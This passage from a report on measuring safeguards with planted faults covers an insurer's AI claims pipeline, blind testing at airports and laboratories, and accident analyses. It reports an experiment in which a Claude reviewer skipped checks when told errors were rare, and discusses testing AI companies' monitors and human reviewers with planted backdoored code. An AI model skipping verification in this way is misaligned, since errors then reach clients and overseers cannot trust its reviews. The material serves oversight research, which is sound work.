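More importantly, removing reviewers raises the number of misses from 40 to 100, and the miss rate from 20% to 50%. That is an increase of 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 39. With 1,000 real faults a month, this means 300 extra escapes, or somewhere between 210 and 390.

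A trial of this size may not detect a small contribution from the reviewers. In the second pipeline from the earlier comparison, where reviewers and later checks tend to catch the same faults, the expected numbers of misses are 64 and 76. The difference is 6 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to 15, so the insurer couldn't tell whether the reviewers were contributing anything. It would need about 1,000 faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

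The insurer can get a more precise estimate by using the same faults twice. After the reviewers have handled 200 planted faults, the insurer replays the ones they stopped through the later checks, as it did with real claims for the baseline, and counts the marginal catches. The expected count is 60 of 200 in the first pipeline and 12 of 200 in the second. The 95% interval for 12 of 200 is about 3.5% to 10%, much narrower than the interval from two separate groups. Anyone operating the later checks must not have seen the faults before.

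Neither design reproduces everything that would change if the reviewers left. Staff who run the payment controls might become more careful if they knew nobody had read the claims before them. In the running example, the later checks stop 200 real faults a month with reviewers and 500 without, so if a person investigates each one, the staff would also have two and a half times as much of this work. The insurer can test the effect of the extra work by giving the staff that many cases for a few weeks and seeing whether their catch rate falls.

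### When the checks miss nothing

Suppose the insurer is most worried about wrongly refused operations. It plants 200 of them with the reviewers absent, and the remaining checks stop every one. This is encouraging, but the checks could still miss some real cases. If their true miss rate were p, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

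p = 3 / n

If the checks catch all 200 planted faults, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 1.5%. Checks that miss 1.5% of such faults would still catch all 200 about one time in 20. If the AI system wrongly refused 100 operations a month, a 1.5% miss rate would mean 18 undetected wrong refusals a year.

To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. At 200 a month that would take 15 months, and a single miss would raise the required number to about 4,700. Very small samples leave much more uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues' auditor caught all 12 defects in their test, but they report a 95% interval of 75.8% to 100%, so the auditor could be missing almost a quarter of such defects.

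The trials also have to be independent. An automated rule that stops one invoice dated 31 February will stop 3,000 of them, so the insurer learns little from the other 2,999. Similarly, 3,000 variations on ten templates are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. For the most serious faults, adding a fixed rule or keeping a human reviewer will often be more practical than trying to prove such a low miss rate.

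### Faults that wait for a trigger

The trials so far have used faults that someone could recognise by reading the claim. Latent faults may look harmless until something triggers them, so they need a different kind of test.

Google had such a fault in 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report because the outage disrupted Ventrata's online checkout. On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to its cloud services are within their permitted limits. Engineers released it region by region without problems, because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change and nobody made one during the release. On 12 June, someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

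Releasing the code slowly didn't help, because no region contained the trigger. A test with a blank policy would have exposed the fault immediately. Google's engineers had included a switch to turn off the new feature, and they finished turning it off within 40 minutes. In one large region, though, so many tasks restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. A test of a delayed fault should therefore continue until the system is working normally again.

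For delayed faults, the insurer's register also needs to list the condition that should trigger the fault and the date on which that condition will arise. Suppose the AI system pays a small claim correctly but records the date of diagnosis a year too early. Most checks would let the claim through because the payment is correct. Nine months later, the claimant needs an operation, and the system rejects the claim because the illness now appears to predate the policy. To test for this fault, the insurer can plant the wrong date in a copy of its records and then submit the second claim. It would score whether any check detects the wrong date before the rejection, whether any check stops the rejection, and how long either takes.

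The insurer can test many such faults without waiting a year by replaying a year's data. It builds a copy of the whole pipeline, disconnects it from payments and letters, and sets its clock back 12 months. It then feeds in the year's 1.2 million claims in their original order, with the planted faults among them. If the copy can process a month of claims in a day, the replay takes 12 days. Policies still renew, and customers still reach annual limits and file second claims, in the usual sequence.

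The records in the copy have to be as they were at the start of the year. If they include corrections that staff made later, some faults will seem to disappear by themselves. The AI system may also have an unfair advantage if its developers used last year's claims to train or adjust it. Part of the replay should run at normal speed, because a faster clock can hide faults that depend on real time, such as those involving a nightly payment file that takes three hours to process.

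Last year's data won't show how the system handles a policy wording that the insurer introduced last month, so someone has to add new conditions by hand. These might include blank fields, a missing data feed, a change in the law or a sudden wave of claims after a storm. The number of combinations grows quickly. NBS gives the example of a program that responds to eight characteristics of its input and so has up to 256 types of input to test. Changing one condition at a time would take only eight runs but would miss any fault that needs two or more conditions together. The Microsoft 365 outage needed three conditions, and Microsoft's final incident report (2026) described the combination as within normal operating parameters.

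Some faults appear only when a system is busy. To find them, the insurer can raise the load on the copy step by step, to the highest level it has recorded and then well beyond. It should also take some servers out of service during the test, since real peaks can occur during maintenance. The copy has to run on hardware like that used in production, not on weaker machines like those in Microsoft's load tests.

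The insurer should continue to plant ordinary faults during the load test, because some checks "fail open", meaning they let work through unchecked when they break down or run out of time. After its outage, Google decided to make Service Control fail open so that a broken check would no longer stop customers' requests. That is reasonable for a service whose customers mostly need it to stay available. If an insurer's fraud check did the same, every claim would pass while the check was down, and customers would have no reason to complain about being paid quickly.

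### How often to test a check that can fail silently

Safeguards in chemical plants can fail without anyone noticing. A valve that should close when a tank is about to overflow may stay open for years, and if it gets stuck, nothing looks different until the tank overfills. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the probability of such a hidden failure grows until a test reveals it and someone repairs it.

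A simple formula gives the average share of time for which the safeguard is out of action. Let λ be the average number of silent failures a year, and T the time between tests in years. As long as λT is small, the probability of a failure between two tests is about λT. The failure is about equally likely to happen at any point between them, so on average it lasts for half the interval, T/2, before the next test reveals it. The expected time out of action per interval is therefore λT × T/2, and dividing by the length of the interval gives

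average time out of action ≈ λT / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the same result by averaging the probability of failure over the interval between tests. They assume that failures occur at a constant rate, that every test reveals any failure, that repair time is small enough to ignore, and that the safeguard is as good as new afterwards. The approximation gets less accurate as the interval grows. With an average of one failure every two years and a test once a year, it gives 25%, but the exact figure is about 21%.

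Suppose the insurer's later checks all depend on one piece of software, which silently stops working once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5. While the software is down, every fault the later checks would have stopped becomes an escape, which is 200 faults a month with the reviewers present and 500 without them.

| Time between tests | Average time out of action | Extra escapes a month with reviewers | Extra escapes a month without reviewers |
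|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6% | 13 | 31 |
| One month | 2% | 4 | 10 |
| One week | 0.5% | 1 | 2 |

Once the reviewers are removed, each silent failure adds two and a half times as many escapes, so a testing schedule that was adequate before may not be afterwards. The averages also understate how bad a single failure can be. With quarterly tests, a failure lasts about six and a half weeks on average and adds about 750 escapes, perhaps after two years in which failures added none. With weekly tests, a failure adds about 58.

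The insurer can rearrange the formula to choose the test interval, T. If it accepts the checks being out of action 1% of the time, T is 2 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.04 years, or about two weeks.

These frequent tests can be small. If the later checks normally catch half of all planted faults, they have only about a one-in-1,000 chance of missing ten in a row while working properly, so ten planted faults a week are enough to show that the checks have stopped working completely. A gradual decline is much harder to detect. The insurer would need about 200 planted faults, or 20 weeks of these tests, for a good chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%.

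The table assumes that each test reveals every silent failure, which is often untrue. HSE notes that engineers can't test some components without destroying them, stopping the plant or putting workers in danger, and that some test methods simply miss certain kinds of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, therefore divide failures into those that the regular test reveals and those that stay hidden until a complete overhaul. If the regular test reveals a share c of failures, and overhauls take place at a longer interval L, the average time out of action is about

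cλT / 2 + (1 − c)λL / 2

Suppose the insurer's weekly test reveals 80% of silent failures and a full audit once a year reveals the rest. Failures that the weekly test reveals put the checks out of action 0.4% of the time, and those that only the audit reveals do so 5% of the time. The total, 5.4%, is hardly better than with a perfect test every three months. Testing daily would barely help, but a full audit every three months would reduce the total to 1.6%.

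Planted-fault trials have a gap of this kind. Because the insurer stops each planted claim just before payment, it learns whether the checks raise an alarm but not whether the alarm would block the payment. Engineers accept a similar limitation when they test a valve by closing it only 10% or 15%, which shows that it isn't stuck without interrupting production. They still have to close it fully from time to time. Likewise, the insurer could occasionally let a small planted payment go through to a bank account it owns.

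A second check can compensate for infrequent testing if it catches the same faults and fails independently. Lundteigen and Rausand give the average share of time that both are out of action as (λT)² / 3. With quarterly tests this is 0.5%, as good as testing a single check every week. But if a tenth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at the company that supplies the AI model for both, the figure doubles to about 1%. In their example of three sensors, of which at least two must work, shared causes account for 10% of failures but about 87% of the time out of action.

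An insurer with a new pipeline will have to guess the failure rate at first, and clean results narrow it down slowly. After two years without a silent failure, the rate could still be 1.5 a year, three times the rate in the example. Pooling results from several similar checks helps. Until there is enough data, it is safer to assume a high rate and test often.

A constant failure rate also describes valves better than software, which often breaks because someone has changed it. Netflix's engineers change their system hundreds of times a day, which Basiri, Behnam and colleagues say reduces their confidence in past experiments. They run Chaos Monkey continuously on weekdays and Chaos Kong once a month. The insurer should also repeat its short test after every change to the AI model, its instructions, the policy wording or the checks themselves, even if the weekly test ran the day before.

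## How well planted-fault tests predict real detection

A planted-fault trial predicts how well reviewers detect real faults only if planted and real faults are about equally hard to find and reviewers work no harder during the trial than at other times. Airports and laboratories have long used planted test items, and their experience suggests that such tests tend to overstate how well people perform in normal work.

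### Airport screening

Airport screeners check X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener's hit rate is the share of these inserted weapons that the screener reports. At many airports in the European Union, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

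Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport with an average hit rate of 88%. They asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 projected images. In 24% of the images, the weapon was badly placed or aligned, for example seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it put the weapon in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such oddities can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

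The hit rate also depends on who chooses the pictures. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may replace pictures that screeners nearly always recognise and reassess those they often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. This is sensible for training, but it means the hit rate partly depends on the agency's choices. The insurer would have the same problem if it stopped using every planted claim that its reviewers found easy.

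Projected images test only the person at the screen. Undercover tests, in which someone carries a fake bomb or gun through the checkpoint, also test the equipment and the procedures. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general ran such tests at 20 airports and found failures in all three, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019).

Undercover airport tests also allow unusually large comparisons of how screeners perform with testers they might recognise and with strangers. TSA's local staff used to run about 6,500 tests a year. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse. TSA officials told GAO that the local results had probably made screeners look better than they were. Some airports had struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

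GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compares about 15,600 later tests, in which local and headquarters teams used the same scenarios. In each of three six-month periods, headquarters teams recorded lower checkpoint detection rates than local teams did, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable data. For checked baggage, the difference was within that limit. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew a test was under way because local testers always used the same bag.

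The government keeps the detection rates secret, so the size of the gap isn't public. Leaks may not explain the whole gap, because about 80 local teams assembled their own test items, using some parts they bought themselves, and some of these items may have been easier to find. But both comparisons show a gap in the same direction, and the auditors saw how screeners could tell that a test was under way.

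A separate TSA inspection office takes more care. Its teams tell the airport's security director about a test only just before it starts, test several checkpoints at once, and leave after the first round, because word spreads quickly. They also discard results from screeners who have seen the same test item before. The insurer could do much the same by sending planted claims to all its review teams within the same few days and never giving a reviewer two versions of one claim.

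### Laboratories

Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. In many laboratory testing programmes, staff don't know what a test sample contains but do know that it is a test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, although it measures ordinary samples only once. Averaging four independent measurements halves the random error, so the test would overstate the precision of the laboratory's ordinary results. Anecdotal reports also describe laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives.

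*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 national study that sent forensic laboratories one set of declared test samples and another set disguised as routine work. False positives and false negatives were both more common on the disguised samples. Instruments have improved a great deal since then, but how analysts behave when they know they are being tested probably hasn't changed as much. Declared tests may also be easier than routine casework. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that they differ from it in packaging and paperwork, and that several scholars consider them too easy.

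The Houston Forensic Science Center, where Hundl and colleagues work, has shown that a laboratory can keep its tests blind with enough effort. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections invents a name, address and offence for each case and obtains a real police case number. It buys blood with a known alcohol content and packs it in police kits. For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers had their own prints entered in the local database under false identities. Between 2015 and 2018, the division submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, or about 5% of those submitted.

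At that rate, recognition would distort the insurer's results only slightly. Suppose reviewers normally catch 60% of faults but catch every planted fault they recognise as a test. If they recognise 5% of planted faults, their measured catch rate will be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60, or 62%. If they recognise 30%, it will be 72%. The insurer should therefore ask reviewers to report suspected tests, and should include some sound claims to see how often they wrongly suspect one. The reported share is still a minimum, since reviewers may recognise a test without reporting it.

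### Rare faults and extra vigilance

Even a perfectly disguised test can change the detection rate by making faults more common. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When people rarely find anything, they stop searching sooner and more readily answer that nothing is there.

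Some of those misses may have been slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect disappeared when people could correct an answer they had given too quickly. But a study of experienced radiologists suggests that slips aren't the whole explanation. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They also knew they were in a study, so rarity may not account for the whole difference. The combined effect still matters to the insurer, because a careless trial would both make faults more common and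 reveal that it was a test.

Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that airports project fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert by giving them more targets, and that the fake weapons also provide feedback that real threats almost never do. The hit rate therefore describes screeners who see fake weapons regularly. If an airport turned the software off, its last hit rate might be a poor predictor of how well the screeners would do a month later. TSA did turn it off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because of software problems, and in 2013 nearly 14% of US airports reported no results. GAO recommended collecting complete results and later recorded that recommendation as implemented.

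For the insurer, planting fewer faults disturbs the reviewers less but gives a less precise estimate of the catch rate. The table assumes the usual 100,000 real claims a month, of which 1,000 are faulty, and a true catch rate of 60%.

| Planted faults a month | Share of all claims that are faulty | 95% margin of error after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05% | ±14 percentage points |
| 200 | 1.2% | ±7 percentage points |
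| 1,000 | 2.0% | ±3 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 5.7% | ±1.4 percentage points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of faults planted, so halving it requires planting four times as many. The insurer could plant 50 a month for four months and get the same precision as planting 200 in one month, provided the AI system and the reviewers don't change in the meantime.

A rise from 1% to 1.2% probably matters little, but the change is much larger for rare, serious types of fault. If the AI system wrongly refuses 100 operations a month and the insurer plants 200 more, reviewers will see three times as many wrongful refusals as before and may start looking for them. The insurer can test for this by randomly choosing half of its reviewers to receive four times as many planted faults as the other half, then comparing the two groups' catch rates. A clear difference would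 show that planting affects vigilance. The insurer would then have to estimate the catch rate from the group that received fewer planted faults, or keep planting permanently, as airports do.

Extra vigilance does more harm to the decision when it affects the staff who run the later checks, because it makes removing the reviewers look safer than it is. Extra vigilance among the reviewers makes them look better than they are, so the insurer may keep a review layer it doesn't need. Suppose the staff who run the later checks catch 50% of planted faults but only 40% of real ones. The insurer would expect 500 harmful escapes a month without reviewers but get 600.

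### Artificial faults and real ones

Software engineers have studied the realism of artificial faults most closely. They use the term "mutant" for a program with one small automatic change. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults from five programs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the real fault also exposed mutants that the other tests had missed. Another 10% would have needed better rules for making mutants. The remaining 17%, mostly faults whose repair required changing the algorithm or deleting code, had no good counterpart among the mutants.

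Later studies had mixed results. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, noted that a larger set of tests will find more mutants and more real faults simply because it is larger. When they compared sets of the same size, the correlation between mutants found and real faults found was weak. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?*, examined about 1,500 serious bugs at Google and found that mutants would have revealed a missing test for about 70% of them. Mutants therefore seem useful for finding gaps in a set of tests, but the share of mutants caught is a poor estimate of the share of real faults caught. These studies used faults from before AI systems wrote much code, and AI systems may make different mistakes.

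Researchers have recently begun to test AI reviewers with planted errors too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper, such as the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion.

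An omission is hard to notice because everything left on the page may be correct. An insurance file might lack the letter showing that a treatment is excluded, and the decision to pay would look reasonable. People who plant faults tend to think of wrong statements, so the insurer should include some deletions too.

The 71% figure depends heavily on Litvak's choices. His first set of errors was so easy that the models found almost all of them, and he revised it several times to make it harder. With one more revision, the best score might have been 50%. He also spread the errors evenly over many categories, although nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. He didn't count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and the other comments could be anything from nonsense to correct reports of real flaws in the original papers.

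Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how much detection depends on the type and severity of the error. They planted 357 errors, ranging over three grades from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and tested 12 reviewing systems. When the systems reviewed clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly wrong. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable, and 67% of the mathematical objections that the leading systems raised on the machine-learning papers were false.

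The researchers' own system had the highest overall detection rate in astrophysics, at 71%, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest in machine learning, at 81%. Detection rates varied widely by type of error. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the same instructions found 80% of numerical errors but only 18% of misused citations. In machine learning it found 58% of misused citations, probably because it had learned more of that field's literature.

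The mix of errors therefore matters as much as it did for the insurer's wrong sums and misapplied policy terms. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, where the four types were about equally common. If 70% of real errors were misused citations and the other three types made up 10% each, it would find only about 36%, even with the same detection rate for each type.

Instructions also made a large difference. With the same model and tools, Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers simply asked for a referee's report, and 61% when they gave it detailed instructions. It only read each paper and replied after the short request, but wrote programs to check the numbers when given the detailed instructions. It never fetched the cited papers in either case, although it could have. A trial is therefore a poor guide to how an AI reviewer will perform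 in daily use if the reviewer has better instructions in the trial.

The insurer can check how realistic its planted faults are by comparing how often reviewers catch them with how often they catch real ones. In the blind parallel review described earlier, reviewers caught 30 of the 50 real faults that the examiners found. If they also catch 120 of 200 planted faults, both rates are 60%. That is some evidence that the planted faults are realistic, but the 95% interval for the difference is about ±15 percentage points, so they could still be noticeably easier to catch. The comparison also leaves out any real faults that the examiners missed. It becomes more useful as the insurer adds data from later months, and it should be done separately for each type of fault.

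### When an AI reviewer believes errors are rare

An AI reviewer may also check less when it expects few errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model review one-page financial briefs written by another Claude model. Each brief contained nine figures, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs. The reviewer could look up the original accounts line by line. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and each error that reached the client counted as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

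The reviewer followed this arithmetic almost exactly. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked either nothing or everything in 96% of its reviews. At a stated rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or more it checked every line in all of them. Lijo then gave it 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed a wrong figure in nine briefs. When it knew the true rate, it checked the same drafts and missed no wrong figures.

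With about 12 wrong figures in the 40 drafts, the reviewer's catch rate fell from 100% to about 25% because of the error rate stated in its instructions. Its ability hadn't changed, since it still corrected every wrong figure that its lookups revealed. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified but checked nothing.

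This was a small experiment with one reviewer model, and other models might respond less strongly. It also isn't a replication of the prevalence effect, because each review was a separate session. The reviewer responded only to what Lijo told it, so a long run of sound drafts couldn't make it less careful.

If the insurer uses an AI reviewer, it should run planted-fault trials with the exact instructions the reviewer has in production, including any statement about how reliable the claims system is. The insurer should be especially careful about basing that statement on its own fault record, because the recorded fault rate falls when the human reviewers leave, even if the true rate doesn't. An AI reviewer given the lower figure might check less just as more faults were reaching it.

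### Human reviewers at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues propose planted flaws as a standard measure for companies that use AI agents in their own research. A company would hide flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout its agents' work and report the share that got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions it reserves for people, and report how often those people overruled the flawed proposals.

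Outside researchers have tested some companies' automated monitors in this way, but as of November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has said that it did not run extensive evaluations of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. As with the insurer's reviewers before its trial, nobody outside can say what share of faults the companies' safety reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues also cite the airport evidence to argue that planted-fault tests probably overstate real detection.

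The proposed measure counts only flaws that get past everyone, so a flaw that a monitor flags would seem to count as caught even if no person ever read the flag. At Anthropic, for example, people read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week, or one in 2,000. Automated filtering should give a serious flaw a much better chance of being read, but nobody outside the company knows how much better. It would be more informative to report the share of planted flaws that monitors flag, the share of flagged flaws that reach a person, and the share of those that the person recognises.

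To measure the last figure, the company would have to give planted flaws directly to its reviewers, who read so few transcripts that they would soon notice if many were planted. If the company planted five a week, a tenth of what the reviewers now read, it would need 40 weeks to plant 200.

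## Learning from accidents in which safeguards had weakened

A trial with planted faults measures how well a check works during the weeks it runs, but not what an organisation will do to that check over the next five years, as budgets tighten and nothing seems to go wrong. Accident investigators have studied how safeguards weaken in this way for decades, often with access to internal documents and the people who wrote them.

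### How several defences fail together

The British psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how accidents get past safeguards in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard that gets through one slice usually hits solid cheese in the next. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, such as an operator opening the wrong valve. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such as poor design or understaffing, which managers may have created years earlier.

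Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that bad luck is usually the wrong explanation when several safeguards fail together. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together only one time in 1,000. But managers look for savings and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures push everyday practice towards the limit of what is safe. Rasmussen thought that layered defences tend to degrade under this pressure because losing one layer has no immediate visible effect while the others still hold. The people who run one layer may also not know how far their colleagues have already cut back the others.

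Suppose a dangerous situation arises ten times a year at a site with three such safeguards. The site can expect an accident about once in 100 years. If cost-cutting then raises the failure rate of one safeguard from 10% to 40%, the expected interval falls to 25 years. Weakening another in the same way reduces it to about six years, and weakening all three reduces it to 19 months. The manager who makes the first cut has quadrupled the risk, but has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no accident in the next ten years.

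Rasmussen's examples included the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. Most of the methyl isocyanate escaped as gas and killed several thousand people. The plant had at least six safeguards against such a leak.

| Safeguard | Purpose | State on the night |
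|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration unit | Keep the liquid cold, which slows any reaction | Off since June, with the coolant drained |
| Temperature alarm | Warn that the tank was heating up | Useless, because the uncooled tank was always warmer than the alarm's setting |
| Spare tank | Take some of the liquid in an emergency | Operators did not use it |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | On standby, and too small for a leak of this size |
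| Flare tower | Burn off escaping gas | Out of service, because staff had removed a corroded pipe |
| Water sprays | Bring down gas in the air | Working, but the jets did not reach the height of the leak |

The plant was losing money and had stopped producing methyl isocyanate in October. Emergency equipment may have seemed less urgent then, although the tank was still full. The safeguards' failures were also linked, because switching off the refrigeration disabled the alarm and the shortage of money affected the other safeguards.

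Union Carbide has long maintained that an employee put the water in deliberately, while other investigators blame careless pipe cleaning. The safeguards were in the same state either way, so they are more useful to study than the trigger, which may never happen in the same way again.

### Working backwards from an accident

The analyst first lists every safeguard that should have acted, including those that worked. The list should come from design documents, manuals and legal requirements, because one drawn from the story of the accident will leave out any safeguard that everyone had forgotten. For the insurer in the running example, the list would include the reviewers, the consistency tests, the payment controls, the letter telling a claimant why a claim was refused, and the appeal.

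For each safeguard, the analyst then establishes when it weakened, who made the decision, what they hoped to gain and which other safeguard they expected to cover the gap. The analyst should also distinguish safeguards that had weakened from those that were never adequate. At Bhopal, the flare tower was a safeguard that had weakened, but the water sprays could never have reached the gas. In an AI pipeline, software change logs, staffing records and the time reviewers spent on each case can show when a safeguard weakened.

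Next, investigators record who sent each warning, who received it, when, and what the recipient did. Hindsight can badly distort this step. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the ending they had been told as more likely, and mostly didn't realise that knowing it had affected their judgement. An investigator who knows that a plant exploded will likewise find an old memo about a valve more alarming than its first readers did.

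An analyst can reduce this bias by using only documents that existed on the day of each decision and by recording the warnings that proved wrong as well. If the insurer's managers received 40 memos about possible errors in a year and only one proved right, ignoring that memo was less negligent than it looks when considered alone. A stricter method is to remove the outcome from the file, mix the file with others from projects that went well, and ask someone unfamiliar with the case which projects they would have stopped.

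The last step is to turn each finding into a sign that someone can watch for, such as "the refrigeration has been off for two days while the tank is full." Two people checking this would give the same answer, and a manager would know what to do about it. "Poor safety culture" is too vague to be a sign.

### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The software compared benefit claimants' statements with employers' records, decided whether a mismatch was fraud, and collected the money. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains that MiDAS followed logic trees, which were fixed rules that the agency had supplied, and describes it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence."

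When MiDAS detected a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who used the online system had 10 days to answer, and the others had 14. If they didn't answer in time, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that any false statement was unintentional. The software had no way of judging intent. Claimants had to repay the overpaid benefits and pay a penalty of two to four times that amount. One claimant received a bill for $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty.

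The court's account and the agency's own reviews show what happened to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | How it weakened |
|---|---|
| An examiner's judgement | A consultant proposed that the software only recommend decisions, for an examiner to review. The agency let the software issue them. |
| The questionnaire | The new form left out the facts behind the allegation and no longer warned that silence would count as fraud. |
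| Evidence of wages | The agency averaged quarterly wages over the whole quarter, so people could seem to have worked in weeks when they hadn't. |
| The notice of the finding | Many claimants learned of the finding only after the 30-day limit for appeals. |
| The appeal | Notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. |

The agency made most of these choices while designing the system. It aimed to automate as much of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling. Several safeguards weakened in a single project, rather than gradually as Rasmussen described, and the same organisation was responsible for all of them.

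The agency may also have lost an informal safeguard. Its staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh, and the consultant advised the agency to change that culture. The hesitation may have prevented some wrong findings. Even the examiner review that the consultant proposed was biased toward the software, since examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with it.

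The agency later reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had started and then referred to an investigator. An earlier figure of 93% (Associated Press, 2017) covers only about 22,000 of the computer's findings.

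The cases that went to investigators were probably different from the start, so comparing these percentages is a poor way to measure the effect of human review. Suppose both groups began with 85 wrong findings in every 100, and the investigators let all 15 correct ones through. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%, they would have had to stop about 73 of the 85, or 86%. That is hard to believe, because staff who made fraud decisions applied the same logic trees as the computer.

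The agency's records also leave some doubt about which decisions were made by people and which by the system. In one of the lawsuit's cases, an agency witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the system had logged the steps as automatic, and they had taken place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The reasons differed in cases with staff involvement. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in that group, about halfway through the review, to the averaging of quarterly wages. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a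 weekly breakdown, so some of the reversed findings may have been correct. Another 7.5% came from information that had arrived after the decision but that nobody had considered at the time.

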